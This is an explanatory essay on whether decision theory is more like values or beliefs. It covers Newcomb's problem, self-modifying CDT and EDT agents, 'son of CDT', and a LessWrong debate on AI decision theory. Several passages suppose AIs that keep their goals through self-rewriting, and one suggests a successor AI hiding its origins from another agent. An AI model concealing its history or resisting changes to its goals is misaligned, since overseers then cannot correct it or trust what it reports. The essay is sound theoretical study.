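# Is decision theory more like values or like empirical beliefs? The dispute and its consequences for AI preferences

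## Beliefs, values and decision rules

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it cares about. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a company or an AI system. The field contains several rival rules for turning beliefs and values into choices, and philosophers also call each rule a decision theory. The rules lead to the same choice in nearly all everyday situations, but to different choices in a small group of cases, many of them artificial. Those cases have led people to ask whether such a rule is more like an agent's values, on which intelligent beings might differ forever, or more like its beliefs about the world, on which evidence should bring them to agree.

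### From beliefs and values to preferences

The usual model of an agent starts with its beliefs and its values. The agent's beliefs are probabilities, which assign each way the world might be a number between 0 and 1. The more confident the agent is, the higher the number. Its values are a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number based on how much the agent cares about that outcome for its own sake.

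Utilities can be measured by a procedure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer this person a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they no longer mind which they get. If that happens when the chance reaches 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The numbers measure how far apart the outcomes are for one person, but they cannot be compared between people because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

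A preference here is a ranking of the options an agent can choose between, whereas values attach to outcomes. People with the same values can therefore prefer different options if their beliefs differ. Suppose two people are deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk. Both assign a value of 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, 7 to a walk with an umbrella in any weather, and 0 to getting soaked. The first thinks the chance of rain is 0.2, so for her leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and she prefers to leave it. The second thinks the chance is 0.5, which makes leaving it worth only 5, and so prefers to take it.

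Some theorists separate the utility of outcomes from the expected utility of acts, and others don't. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the best known among economists, separated them, while Richard Jeffrey used a single measure of desirability for both. But anyone who wants to know where a preference came from needs some version of the distinction.

What the two walkers did with their numbers has a general form, which the Princeton philosopher Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives as common ground for most decision theories:

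U(a) = Σₒ Pₐ(o) × V(o)

Here a is an option, o is a possible outcome, V(o) is the value of that outcome, and Pₐ(o) is its probability supposing the agent does a. The formula multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results. A rational agent picks an option with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in either case, and that he therefore shouldn't study. His mistake is to use the same probability of passing for both options, when studying would raise it. So the probabilities have to depend on the act, and the rival theories disagree about how.

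Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes Pₐ(o) to be the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), the probability the agent would give to o after learning that it had done a. Roughly, the agent picks the option that would be the best news.

In causal decision theory (CDT), Pₐ(o) is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a, with everything the act can't causally affect held fixed. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* describes a method for finding it, which is to imagine the universe as it will be at the moment of action, change only the physical act, and run the laws of physics forward from there.

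Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill to show the difference between conditioning on an act and intervening on it. If we condition on the agent taking the $1, we would guess that she had a reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. If we intervene, we change only her act and leave the rest of the world as it is, so she ends up $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100. The two methods give the same answer whenever an act goes together with an outcome only because it causes that outcome, so the difference does not show in most choices.

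### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought up the best-known case in which decision theories conflict. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party and published it in 1969.

An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. The agent is 99% confident that the forecast was right, whichever option it takes, and knows that nothing it does now can affect the forecast or the contents of the opaque box. It wants only money and values every dollar equally.

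| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT the probability that the box is full depends on which option the agent supposes itself to take. It is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

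So an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

A causal decision theorist uses a single probability, p, that the box is already full. The choice cannot change what is in the box, so p is the same in both lines:

One box: p × 1,000,000

Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Under CDT, two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. If the agent foresees that it will take both boxes and so sets p at 0.01, two-boxing is worth $11,000 under both CDT and EDT. The theories then differ only over one-boxing, the option the agent is about to reject, which is worth $10,000 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT.

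The two theories conflict even when the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin flip. If its accuracy is q, the evidential value of taking one box is 1,000,000q and that of taking both is 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q, so taking one box has the higher value when q is above 0.5005. The philosopher David Lewis derived this threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) and remarked that it is not a very high standard.

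### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Lewis's main point was that the puzzle can arise without a predictor. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the twin version, the players also know that they reason in the same way. They sit in separate rooms, and neither can influence the other. Each cares only about their own money.

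| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | agent $1,000,000, twin $1,000,000 | agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | agent $1,000, twin $1,000 |

The agent's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the forecast. If the twins are certain to choose alike, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 under EDT and defecting $1,000, so the agent cooperates. Under CDT, the agent treats the probability that the twin cooperates as fixed. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever that probability is, so the agent defects. The EDT agent cooperates only for the sake of its own payoff, not out of kindness to the twin.

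People seldom meet a perfect twin, but the case may be less far-fetched for AI systems. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe a version in which the opponent is a program with identical source code, and they note that other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code or weights.

There are medical cases with the same structure and no second mind in them. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes up a story that tobacco companies once promoted, on which smoking does not cause cancer but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose an agent believes this story. Smoking adds 1 to its utility and cancer subtracts 10, and it puts the chance of cancer at 0.8 given that it smokes and 0.2 given that it does not. On a plain reading of EDT, smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −2, so the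 agent abstains. Under CDT the gene is already there or it isn't, smoking comes out 1 better either way, and the agent smokes. (Some defenders of EDT have refined it so that the agent smokes here too.)

An agent that follows a logical decision theory (LDT), such as Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, evaluates the possible outputs of its own decision procedure. It treats everything that runs or predicts that procedure as depending on the output. The agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because the forecast and the twin's choice both depend on the output. It smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the output has no effect on whether it carries the gene.

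### What the two sides agree on

*Riches and Rationality* contains an exchange between two players of Newcomb's game. Chloe, who took both boxes, tells Erica, who took one, that Erica would be $1,000 richer if she had taken both, no matter what the forecast was. Erica agrees but still thinks she made the right choice. She asks why Chloe isn't rich if Chloe is so smart. Chloe replies that the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her.

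One-boxers and two-boxers seem able to agree on every fact about Newcomb's problem. They can agree on how accurate the predictor is, that the contents of the box were settled beforehand, and that nobody's choice can change them. They can also agree that if a thousand other people played, nearly all the one-boxers would leave with a million dollars and nearly all the two-boxers with a thousand. Because both sides already expect that result, seeing it would give neither a reason to change their mind.

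One-boxers and two-boxers can even accept the same "if" sentences. Two years after his paper on the prisoner's dilemma, Lewis traced the split to two of these in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. One-boxers go by "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". Two-boxers go by the thought that if they took only one box, they would be a thousand dollars poorer than they will be after taking both. An agent can believe both and still have to decide which should guide the choice. Lewis, a firm two-boxer, wanted to show, on terms one-boxers had to accept, that their wealth proves nothing. He concluded with regret that he could not, and called the dispute "a standoff".

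A difference in values does not explain the split either. The problem stipulates that the agent wants only to get as much money as possible, and both sides argue from that assumption. The theories would still disagree if each extra dollar mattered less than the last, though only once the predictor's accuracy was somewhat higher than 0.5005. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports more than 50 years of debate with no consensus in sight. In the 2020 poll of philosophers behind PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31% favoured one, and 31% gave some other answer. Of the 48 respondents who specialised in decision theory, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

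In the formula, Erica and Chloe have the same V and the same P, which is the probabilities each holds before supposing that she takes a particular action. They also agree about what causes what. They differ in how they get from P to Pₐ, and their shared beliefs and love of money don't determine that step.

The difference could still be classed as one of belief, since Pₐ is a probability function. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, takes a similar view. He denies that the rival theories are theories of value, and describes their supporters as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". But Pₐ differs from an ordinary belief, such as a forecast of rain. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which an agent makes from its beliefs in order to choose, and hold that they are not beliefs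 at all. There are also more than three ways to construct these hypotheticals. Kment, for example, would have an agent average the evidential and causal assessments of each option, with weights that depend on how likely it thinks it is that facts beyond its influence already determine what it will do.

The two-ingredient model is therefore incomplete. Besides beliefs and values, an agent needs a rule for constructing Pₐ, and two agents who differ only in that rule can prefer opposite options.

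## The claim that decision theory is like values, and the reply

In early 2026 a user of the web forum LessWrong asked why the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had wanted people to solve decision theory before anyone built a powerful AI. The institute expected the first such system to improve itself by finding and replacing its own flawed parts, and a flawed decision theory would seem to be one of those parts. If the AI noticed that its way of choosing left it open to exploitation, it could work out a better one and switch, just as it would correct a mistaken belief about physics.

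One participant answered that "decision theory is probably more like values than empirical beliefs", because there is no reason to expect all sufficiently intelligent beings to arrive at the same one. Another found this extremely unlikely and was confused about what it could mean.

### The claim

The claimant's argument was only a few sentences long. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Intelligent agents that see enough evidence come to share their empirical beliefs, whatever they believed at first.
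2. Intelligent agents need not come to share their values.
3. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself would end up with a different decision theory from an EDT agent that could do the same.
4. So intelligence and self-improvement do not lead agents to a single decision theory, and in this respect decision theory belongs with values.

The claimant stated the third premise and the conclusion, and assumed the other two. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2018. He said that decision theory has several fixed points, and that CDT develops into an odd successor, "son of CDT", rather than functional decision theory. He concluded that self-improvement might not give an AI the decision theory people want it to have, just as it might not give it the right utility function.

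Some people reject the second premise because they think that there are truths about what is worth wanting, and that a good enough reasoner would discover them just as it would discover that evolution happened. The exchange did not depend on whether they are right.

The step from the third premise to the conclusion is more open to doubt. When a CDT agent rewrites itself, it uses CDT to judge which successor would have the best effects. But an agent might also change its decision theory the way a philosophy student does, by finding an argument convincing. In the same discussion, Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, distinguished philosophical reasoning from reasoning through one's current decision theory. If good philosophical reasoning favours one theory, a CDT agent and an EDT agent that were both open to such reasoning could end up agreeing, even though neither would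 have got there by using its current theory to decide what to become.

### The reply

The critic began by asking whether the claimant really denied that greater intelligence reliably leads agents to cooperate with copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma.

The claimant granted that CDT agents would rewrite themselves into agents that cooperate with their twins. CDT itself recommends this if the agent can act early enough. Suppose a CDT agent expects someone to copy it tomorrow and make the copies play against each other. Turning itself into a cooperator today would cause the copies to be cooperators too. But the claimant still thought that the rewritten agent would behave differently from whatever an EDT agent would turn itself into.

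A commenter in the thread also pointed out that CDT and EDT agents would differ when the CDT agent's commitment cannot causally affect a twin's choice. Suppose an exact twin lives so far away that no signal could ever pass between them. An EDT agent cooperates with this twin as it would with any other. A CDT agent would lose something by committing to cooperate and gain nothing. (Writers on these cases call cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other "acausal trade".) So the claimant's concession applies to copies made after the CDT agent has rewritten itself, but not to the distant twin.

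The critic made a concession too, granting that convergence in decision theory is not total, but denied that this makes it like values.

One reason was that convergence is partial in epistemology too. An agent that gives a hypothesis a probability of zero can never come to believe it, because updating on evidence multiplies that probability by some factor, which leaves it at zero. Agents with different priors therefore converge only within classes, such as agents that rule out the same hypotheses. If partial convergence were enough to make something resemble a value, many beliefs would resemble values too.

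The critic also thought that convergence within classes is still a lot of convergence, and expected decision theories to form classes in much the same way. The critic guessed that all actual minds would belong to one class, but was not confident, and nobody had studied the matter.

At the end of the reply, the critic said that the idea of values as "things you choose" is only partly true. Human minds, and probably AI minds, hold only a sketchy representation of what they value, and turning that into a ranking of options takes a lot of reasoning. This reasoning draws on epistemology and decision theory, so if agents converge on those, their values should move closer together too.

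The comparison with priors only partly answers the claimant, who had already said that, apart from decision theory and values, the main thing that might be "subjective" is the choice of a prior. The claimant and the critic could agree that a decision theory resembles a prior and still disagree about whether it is more like a value or a belief, because the claimant groups priors with values and the critic groups them with beliefs. The comparison does show that the first premise is too simple, since some beliefs never converge either.

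The critic's guess that all actual minds fall into one class would weaken the claimant's argument much more if it were right. But the critic gave no argument for it, and the distant twin is some evidence against it, at least if some actual minds start out with CDT and others with EDT. The claimant's argument needed only that intelligent agents can go on having different values, not that they choose them.

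### Why divide a mind into beliefs and values?

Both speakers classed decision theory as either a belief or a value. Years earlier, Dai (2009) had asked in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* why there should be two categories, and pointed out that the question matters because people see beliefs as more objective than values. His example was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what an idealised humanity would want. That AI would replace people's mistaken beliefs with correct ones but treat their values with much more respect. It might therefore overrule people's decision theories if they counted as beliefs, but would presumably leave them alone if they counted as values.

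Dai divided his puzzle into two questions. One was why human preferences even roughly fit expected utility theory. The theory requires what economists call independence, which means that what an agent prefers to happen in one possible world must not depend on what happens in the others. Suppose a coin toss decides which fruit someone gets. If she prefers an apple to an orange when the coin lands heads, she must still prefer it whatever she would have got for tails. Dai thought human preferences at least roughly satisfy independence, but he did not know why.

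His other question was why we split preferences into these particular parts. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had noticed that a probability function and a utility function can always give way to two probability functions, which can then be mixed until it is no longer clear which one stands for beliefs and which for values. The trick is easiest to see in Jeffrey's version of the theory, in which an agent ranks any proposition X by the expected value of learning that X is true:

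V(X) = Σ P(w) × U(w) / P(X)

Here the sum runs over the possible worlds w in which X is true. Suppose no utility is negative. We can then define a second probability function Q by multiplying each world's probability by its utility and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. V(X) is then Q(X)/P(X) times a constant, and the utilities no longer appear in the formula. If we replace P with the average of P and Q, the ratios change but their order does not, so the agent's preferences stay the same.

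For the walker who left her umbrella at home, a 0.2 chance of rain made leaving it worth 8 and taking it worth 7. Suppose that before deciding she thinks she is equally likely to take it or leave it. After the averaging, her chance of rain if she leaves it falls to about 0.1, and the value of a dry walk without it falls from 10 to about 8.3, while her other two values stay the same. Leaving the umbrella is now worth about 7.5, still more than the 7 for taking it. In Jeffrey's framework, we couldn't tell from any of her preferences whether she is the first walker or a more optimistic one who cares less about having her hands free.

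Dai tentatively explained why minds separate beliefs from values anyway. When new evidence comes in, an agent with beliefs and values has to update only the beliefs, whereas an agent with two probability functions would have to update both. The split also makes it easier to share information, because people who start from a common prior and trust each other can report their conclusions without handing over all the evidence. Dai suggested that evolution may therefore have moved as many differences between people as possible out of their priors and into their utility functions.

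If that is what beliefs are for, a decision theory is an odd sort of belief. Erica and Chloe, the two players of Newcomb's game, could tell each other everything they believed about the boxes and still choose differently. But a decision theory isn't an outcome anyone cares about either, and behaviour alone may not reveal whether a choice came from an agent's decision theory or its values. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?* describes two hypothetical AIs, Angel-4 and DeepSaint-2, which both decide not to occupy many star systems. Angel-4 has a reason from decision theory, such as acausal trade, while DeepSaint-2 has an ethical one.

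### Four senses of "like values"

It may be more useful to ask what someone means by saying that a trait is like a value, since the exchange conflated at least four meanings. In the definitions that follow, a "setting" is the version of a trait that an agent has. For example, EDT is one setting of an agent's decision theory.

- Agents do not converge on it. Agents that start with different settings would go on having different settings, however much evidence they shared and however long they reflected.
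- Self-improvement does not correct it. There are several settings such that an agent with any one of them, if it could rewrite itself, would keep the one it has. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, gave such a trait the name in his title.
- There is no fact about which setting is right. No setting is correct independently of what some agent happens to want or approve of.
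- It is chosen. The agent has its setting because it decided to, and it could have decided otherwise.

On Yudkowsky's definition, CDT is not a setting that lasts, because a CDT agent would replace it. The settings that might last are the theories that CDT and EDT agents would end up with.

One of the four senses can hold without the others, even in fairly ordinary cases. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. The continents would still have drifted if geologists had rejected it forever. So a permanent split between one-boxers and two-boxers would not prove that neither side is right.

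Minds could also agree on values without any fact making those values right. Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes a possible universe in which most intelligent beings have similar preferences because there are facts about what one should prefer and successful civilisations tend to discover them. A reader of Dai's list objected that evolution could produce the same agreement. If every species that neglected its young died out, all the surviving minds would care about their young, whether or not any fact made this right. Self-improvement need not have corrected anyone's values, since the neglectful species might have kept theirs until they died out.

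Self-improvement can also leave a factual mistake in place. An AI that gives zero probability to the Earth being round would refuse to make itself more open-minded on the subject because, judged by its present beliefs, the change would bring only a risk of becoming wrong.

A conviction that people didn't choose may still not spread to others. For example, most people who are horrified by cruelty to animals never decided to be and couldn't stop if someone paid them to, but other people who are just as intelligent don't share the feeling.

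Two more of the possibilities on Dai's list assume that there are no facts about what to value. In one, each person's reflection still settles on a definite answer, but different people may settle on different answers. In the other, reflection is so sensitive to its starting point that drinking a cup of coffee beforehand could change the result, but there are still facts about rationality. In that case, there could be a correct decision theory but no correct values.

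The table sets out how the two speakers would classify four traits. "Yes" means that the trait is like a value in that sense.

| | Agents do not converge on it | Self-improvement does not correct it | No fact about which setting is right | It is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A belief about gravity | Both no | Both no | Both no | Both no |
| A prior | Claimant perhaps, critic partly: contested | Claimant perhaps, critic partly: contested | Claimant perhaps, critic gave no answer: contested | Neither gave an answer |
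| A decision theory | Claimant yes, critic only partly: contested | Claimant yes, critic only partly: contested | Claimant perhaps, critic gave no answer: contested | Neither gave an answer |
| A final goal | Claimant yes, critic only partly: contested | Claimant yes, critic only partly: contested | Claimant perhaps, critic gave no answer: contested | Claimant gave no answer, critic only partly |

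Some of these answers are inferences. Neither speaker discussed gravity, but both treated ordinary empirical beliefs as clearly unlike values. The answer "Perhaps" appears because the claimant used the word "subjective", which could have any of the first three senses.

The disagreement about facts comes mostly from other writers. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog post also published on LessWrong, denies that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. In the universe where Dai's civilisations discover what to prefer, there are facts about preferences, decision theories and priors. *Probability is Subjectively Objective* reports that the physicist E. T. Jaynes thought probability was in the mind but held that only one prior is correct for a given state of information.

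The main evidence that decision theory is like values is that CDT and EDT agents would rewrite themselves into different things. This supports the claim that the two are alike in how they affect self-improvement. Concluding that agents' decision theories would not converge also requires assuming that agents have no other way of changing their minds. The evidence cannot show that there is no fact about which theory is right, because an AI certain that the Earth isn't round would also refuse correction, even though there is a fact about the Earth's shape.

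## Decision theories that endorse themselves

Self-improvement might not correct an agent's decision theory. Of the four ways in which a decision theory might be like a value, this is the one that writers on AI have worked out in most detail. We can study it by imagining an agent that can rewrite itself however it likes, without using any resources, and working out what it would do.

Let S(T) be the decision theory that an agent with theory T would install in itself. The agent uses T to work out what installing each available theory is worth, then picks the best. A theory is reflectively stable if S(T) = T, meaning that an agent with that theory would keep it. S(T) also depends on the agent's beliefs and values, and on the problems it expects to face.

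### The murder pill

Yudkowsky's account of reflectively consistent degrees of freedom starts with values. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would then kill, and he doesn't want people to die. He judges the pill by the values he has now, not the ones it would give him. For the same reason, an AI that wants only paperclips would refuse to become one that wants human flourishing, and it would still want paperclips however much it improved itself in other ways.

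Other defects should disappear as an AI improves. Yudkowsky's examples are failing to understand general relativity, losing to people at poker, and crashing when shown a picture of a dolphin. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to fix these defects, because they make the goal harder to achieve.

Yudkowsky thinks a decision theory may be more like the wish for paperclips than like a weakness at poker, because son of CDT and updateless decision theory "both seem to be reflectively consistent in different ways". He gives this as one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied decision theory rather than computer vision. He extends the point to priors.

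The parallel with Gandhi is imperfect, though. An agent that stops wanting something will usually get less of it, so agents with almost any values have a reason to keep them. (There are exceptions, such as when someone promises to save a million lives if Gandhi takes the pill.) But an agent that changes its decision theory still wants the same things, and it might get more of them. So a decision theory might not be stable, and we have to check each one.

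### One agent and two predictors

Suppose an agent can rewrite itself today and knows that it will then play Newcomb's game twice, against different predictors. The early predictor scanned the agent yesterday and has already prepared her boxes. The late predictor will scan it tomorrow and then prepare hers. Both are always right, and the early predictor took into account any rewriting the agent would do today. The stakes are the usual $1,000,000 and $1,000. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* has a similar example, in which the agent rewrites itself at 7am and the scans take place at 6am and 8am.

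If a CDT agent rewrites its decision procedure today, the late predictor will base her forecast on the new procedure, so the rewrite causes her forecast. Installing one-boxing for her game is worth $1,000,000, and installing two-boxing is worth $1,000.

Nothing the agent does today can affect the contents of the early predictor's boxes. If p is the probability that her opaque box is full, installing one-boxing for her game has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and installing two-boxing has an expected value $1,000 higher. If p is 0.5, the expected values are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

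An EDT agent still takes into account the correlation between yesterday's scan and what it will do. Installing one-boxing is strong evidence that the early predictor foresaw one-boxing, so the agent values it at $1,000,000 in that predictor's game too, and values installing two-boxing at only $1,000. The table shows the total payoffs from the two games.

| What the agent installs | Worth under CDT (p = 0.5) | Worth under EDT |
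|---|---|---|
| One-box against both predictors | $1,500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| One-box against the late predictor, two-box against the early one | $1,501,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box against the late predictor, one-box against the early one | $501,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box against both predictors | $502,000 | $2,000 |

The CDT agent modifies itself to one-box against the late predictor and two-box against the early one. CDT is therefore not stable, because if the agent stayed as it was, it would two-box against both and expect to get $999,000 less.

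The CDT agent doesn't turn itself into an LDT agent, even though LDT agents get a million dollars from each predictor. An LDT agent one-boxes against both, and under CDT that is worth $1,000 less than the mixed policy of two-boxing against the early predictor and one-boxing against the later one. The early predictor foresaw this and left her box empty, so the CDT agent ends up with $1,001,000, while an EDT or LDT agent would have had $2,000,000. The CDT agent would install the mixed policy even if it worked out that the box must be empty.

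The EDT result depends on the correlation between the agent's choice and the contents of the box. If the agent had already read the early predictor's forecast, its choice would give it no further evidence about the contents, and an EDT agent would install two-boxing for that game as well.

### Son of CDT

Roughly, an agent that follows son of CDT acts like an LDT agent towards predictors that learned about it after the rewrite, and like a CDT agent towards those that learned about it before.

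An example in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a MIRI report by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), shows the reason for this odd dividing line. Its four steps can be set on successive days. On Monday a CDT agent has a chance to rewrite itself. On Tuesday someone copies it. On Wednesday each copy has a chance to rewrite itself, and on Thursday the copies play a prisoner's dilemma that pays each of them 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. On Monday the agent turns itself into a cooperator, as the claimant granted. But if it misses that chance, neither copy will change on Wednesday, since under CDT a copy's rewrite has no effect on what the other does.

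The agent wants the same things on both days. But a CDT agent always works out the effects of its acts from the present moment, treating the past as fixed, and by Wednesday the copying has happened. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as a drift in what the agent is optimising for, which a CDT agent would want to prevent. It can do so by rewriting itself at time t to follow, from then on, whichever plan has the best causal effects as judged from t. We can call the resulting theory CDTₜ.

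CDTₜ is stable. An agent that reckons from Monday would not choose on Friday to start reckoning from Friday, because it would judge the change from Monday's point of view. From there, the change could only lose it money, for example by making it two-box against a predictor who scans it on Thursday. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that any further agents it builds will reckon from the same moment. In symbols, S(CDT) = CDTₜ and S(CDTₜ) = CDTₜ.

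The agent's choice depends on whether the rewrite could have affected the predictor's information. It will two-box against a predictor who works from a backup made yesterday, even if she waits until tomorrow to make her prediction. It would also disregard its resemblance to a stranger who happens to think the same way, since the rewrite did not cause that resemblance.

Strangely, there are as many sons of CDT as there are moments at which an agent might rewrite itself. Suppose two identical CDT agents get access to their own code and rewrite themselves, one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. If a predictor scans both on Monday night, the Monday agent will one-box against her and the Tuesday agent will two-box. Neither will ever see a reason to change, so two agents that began with the same decision theory and values will differ permanently because they rewrote themselves on different days.

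### Why EDT is not stable either

An EDT agent has no reason to rewrite itself in the two-predictor example, because it already one-boxes against both predictors. But in other cases it may foresee that learning something true will make it choose badly, and then it too has a reason to rewrite itself.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case of this kind from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. Before every game, the agent must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it.

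Suppose she announces a win. A winning bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays $1, so an EDT agent bets on the Red Sox. If she announces a loss, it again bets on the Red Sox, because it would rather lose $1 than $2. It therefore backs the Red Sox every time, and on average each bet brings in

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7

which is a loss of $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the announcements, since they report nothing that its bet could change, and backs the Yankees. It gains 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 per game, or $7 altogether.

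The EDT agent can do this arithmetic before the first announcement. At that point EDT recommends always betting on the Yankees, so an agent that could rewrite itself would adopt that policy and ignore the announcements.

Almost any agent that expected to become less competent would want to restrict its own future choices. Meacham mentions someone who knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it. He sets such cases aside because we can learn nothing about the decision theory from them. The baseball bettor, by contrast, forgets nothing and follows EDT perfectly.

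The same trouble arises in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Once an EDT agent can see the million dollars, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the money isn't there, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this and doesn't put the million in. An EDT agent that could rewrite itself before looking would make itself one-box regardless of what it saw.

So there is a son of EDT as well, and its cut-off depends on what the agent already knew when it rewrote itself. Meacham finds that an agent whose very first beliefs include the contents of the boxes would take both, even if it could bind itself in advance. For the son of CDT, the cut-off depends on what the rewrite could cause. The son of EDT therefore takes one box and the son of CDT takes both when they face the early predictor, or any predictor who made her forecast before the agent existed, as long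 as the agent doesn't know the forecast.

This supports the claimant's premise that CDT and EDT agents would turn themselves into different things, but it weakens the comparison with values. Self-improvement would leave almost any set of values unchanged, whereas it would move agents away from the ordinary forms of both CDT and EDT. It would correct only some of what people dislike about each theory.

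### An argument over ten dollars

If son of CDT is stable, it might matter whether the agents that end up with it do badly. Yudkowsky and Michael Cohen argued about this on Facebook in 2018. Cohen said he agreed with MIRI on almost everything else, but thought that a superintelligent AI that shared human values and used CDT would have a more than 99% chance of securing a good future. He asked why anyone expected it to fail.

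Yudkowsky replied with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose an LDT agent is known to refuse any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent making the offer treats that refusal as a fact about the world and offers $9.99, because a cent is better than nothing. Yudkowsky said an LDT agent can take nearly all of a CDT agent's gains from trade this way.

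Cohen asked why the CDT agent couldn't replace itself with something unexploitable before any such opponent existed. Yudkowsky answered that it would see no point, because it would predict that the LDT agent would refuse low offers from any successor it built, and it would see no way for its choice of successor to change that. So it would build one that gives in.

Cohen doubted that an LDT agent could tell which agents to treat in this way. It couldn't single out every agent created after some CDT agent had existed, because at least one human has presumably been a causal decision theorist, so everyone would qualify. If it treated any kind of successor fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind. Yudkowsky said that son of CDT is a particular algorithm that all CDT agents should tend to build, and that it is as well defined as CDT. But Cohen thought that son of CDT "could be literally anything",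 depending on which opponents the CDT agent expected to meet.

He also objected that the first superintelligent AI could prevent anyone from ever building a rival, so there would be no LDT agent to exploit it. He admitted that he would be conceding a good deal if his case rested on this objection.

Linda Linsefors, another participant, pointed out that the LDT agent would need to know the successor's history. A son of CDT could hide its origins, or at least leave the LDT agent unsure of them, and with the right modifications it would then be safe.

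In the copy of the discussion later posted on LessWrong, nobody answers Linsefors or Cohen's last two objections. When someone asked for a paper on how the exploit works, Yudkowsky recommended Arbital's material on logical decision theories. Arbital discusses the ultimatum game, but between players who know each other's code, so it does not deal with a successor that conceals its origin.

Linsefors and Cohen seem to have found a gap. The exploit works only if the LDT agent treats the successor according to its ancestry. If the LDT agent considered only the successor's present code, a CDT agent could cause its successor to be treated better by writing better code, and would do so.

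Soares and Fallenstein had already described a case in which the ancestry is known. A researcher steals an AI system's original source code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the system $150 million each unless the system pays her $100 million. She hates risk and will release it only if confident that the system will pay. Before she decides, the system can rewrite itself so that it never pays.

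If the system were certain to rewrite itself, the researcher would see this in the stolen code and leave it alone. But a CDT agent reasons that her forecast depends on the old code, which it can no longer change. If she expects it to pay, she will release the virus whether or not it rewrites itself, and paying will then be $50 million cheaper than refusing. So it doesn't rewrite itself, and it ends up paying her. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain that its simulated copy would decline the rewrite would spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten. Son of CDT has the same weakness.

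This example shows that son of CDT can be stable and still lose money to someone with the right information. How often anyone would have that information is an empirical question. An AI that is the first of its kind and guards its code well may never meet such a blackmailer.

### Theories that recommend their own replacement

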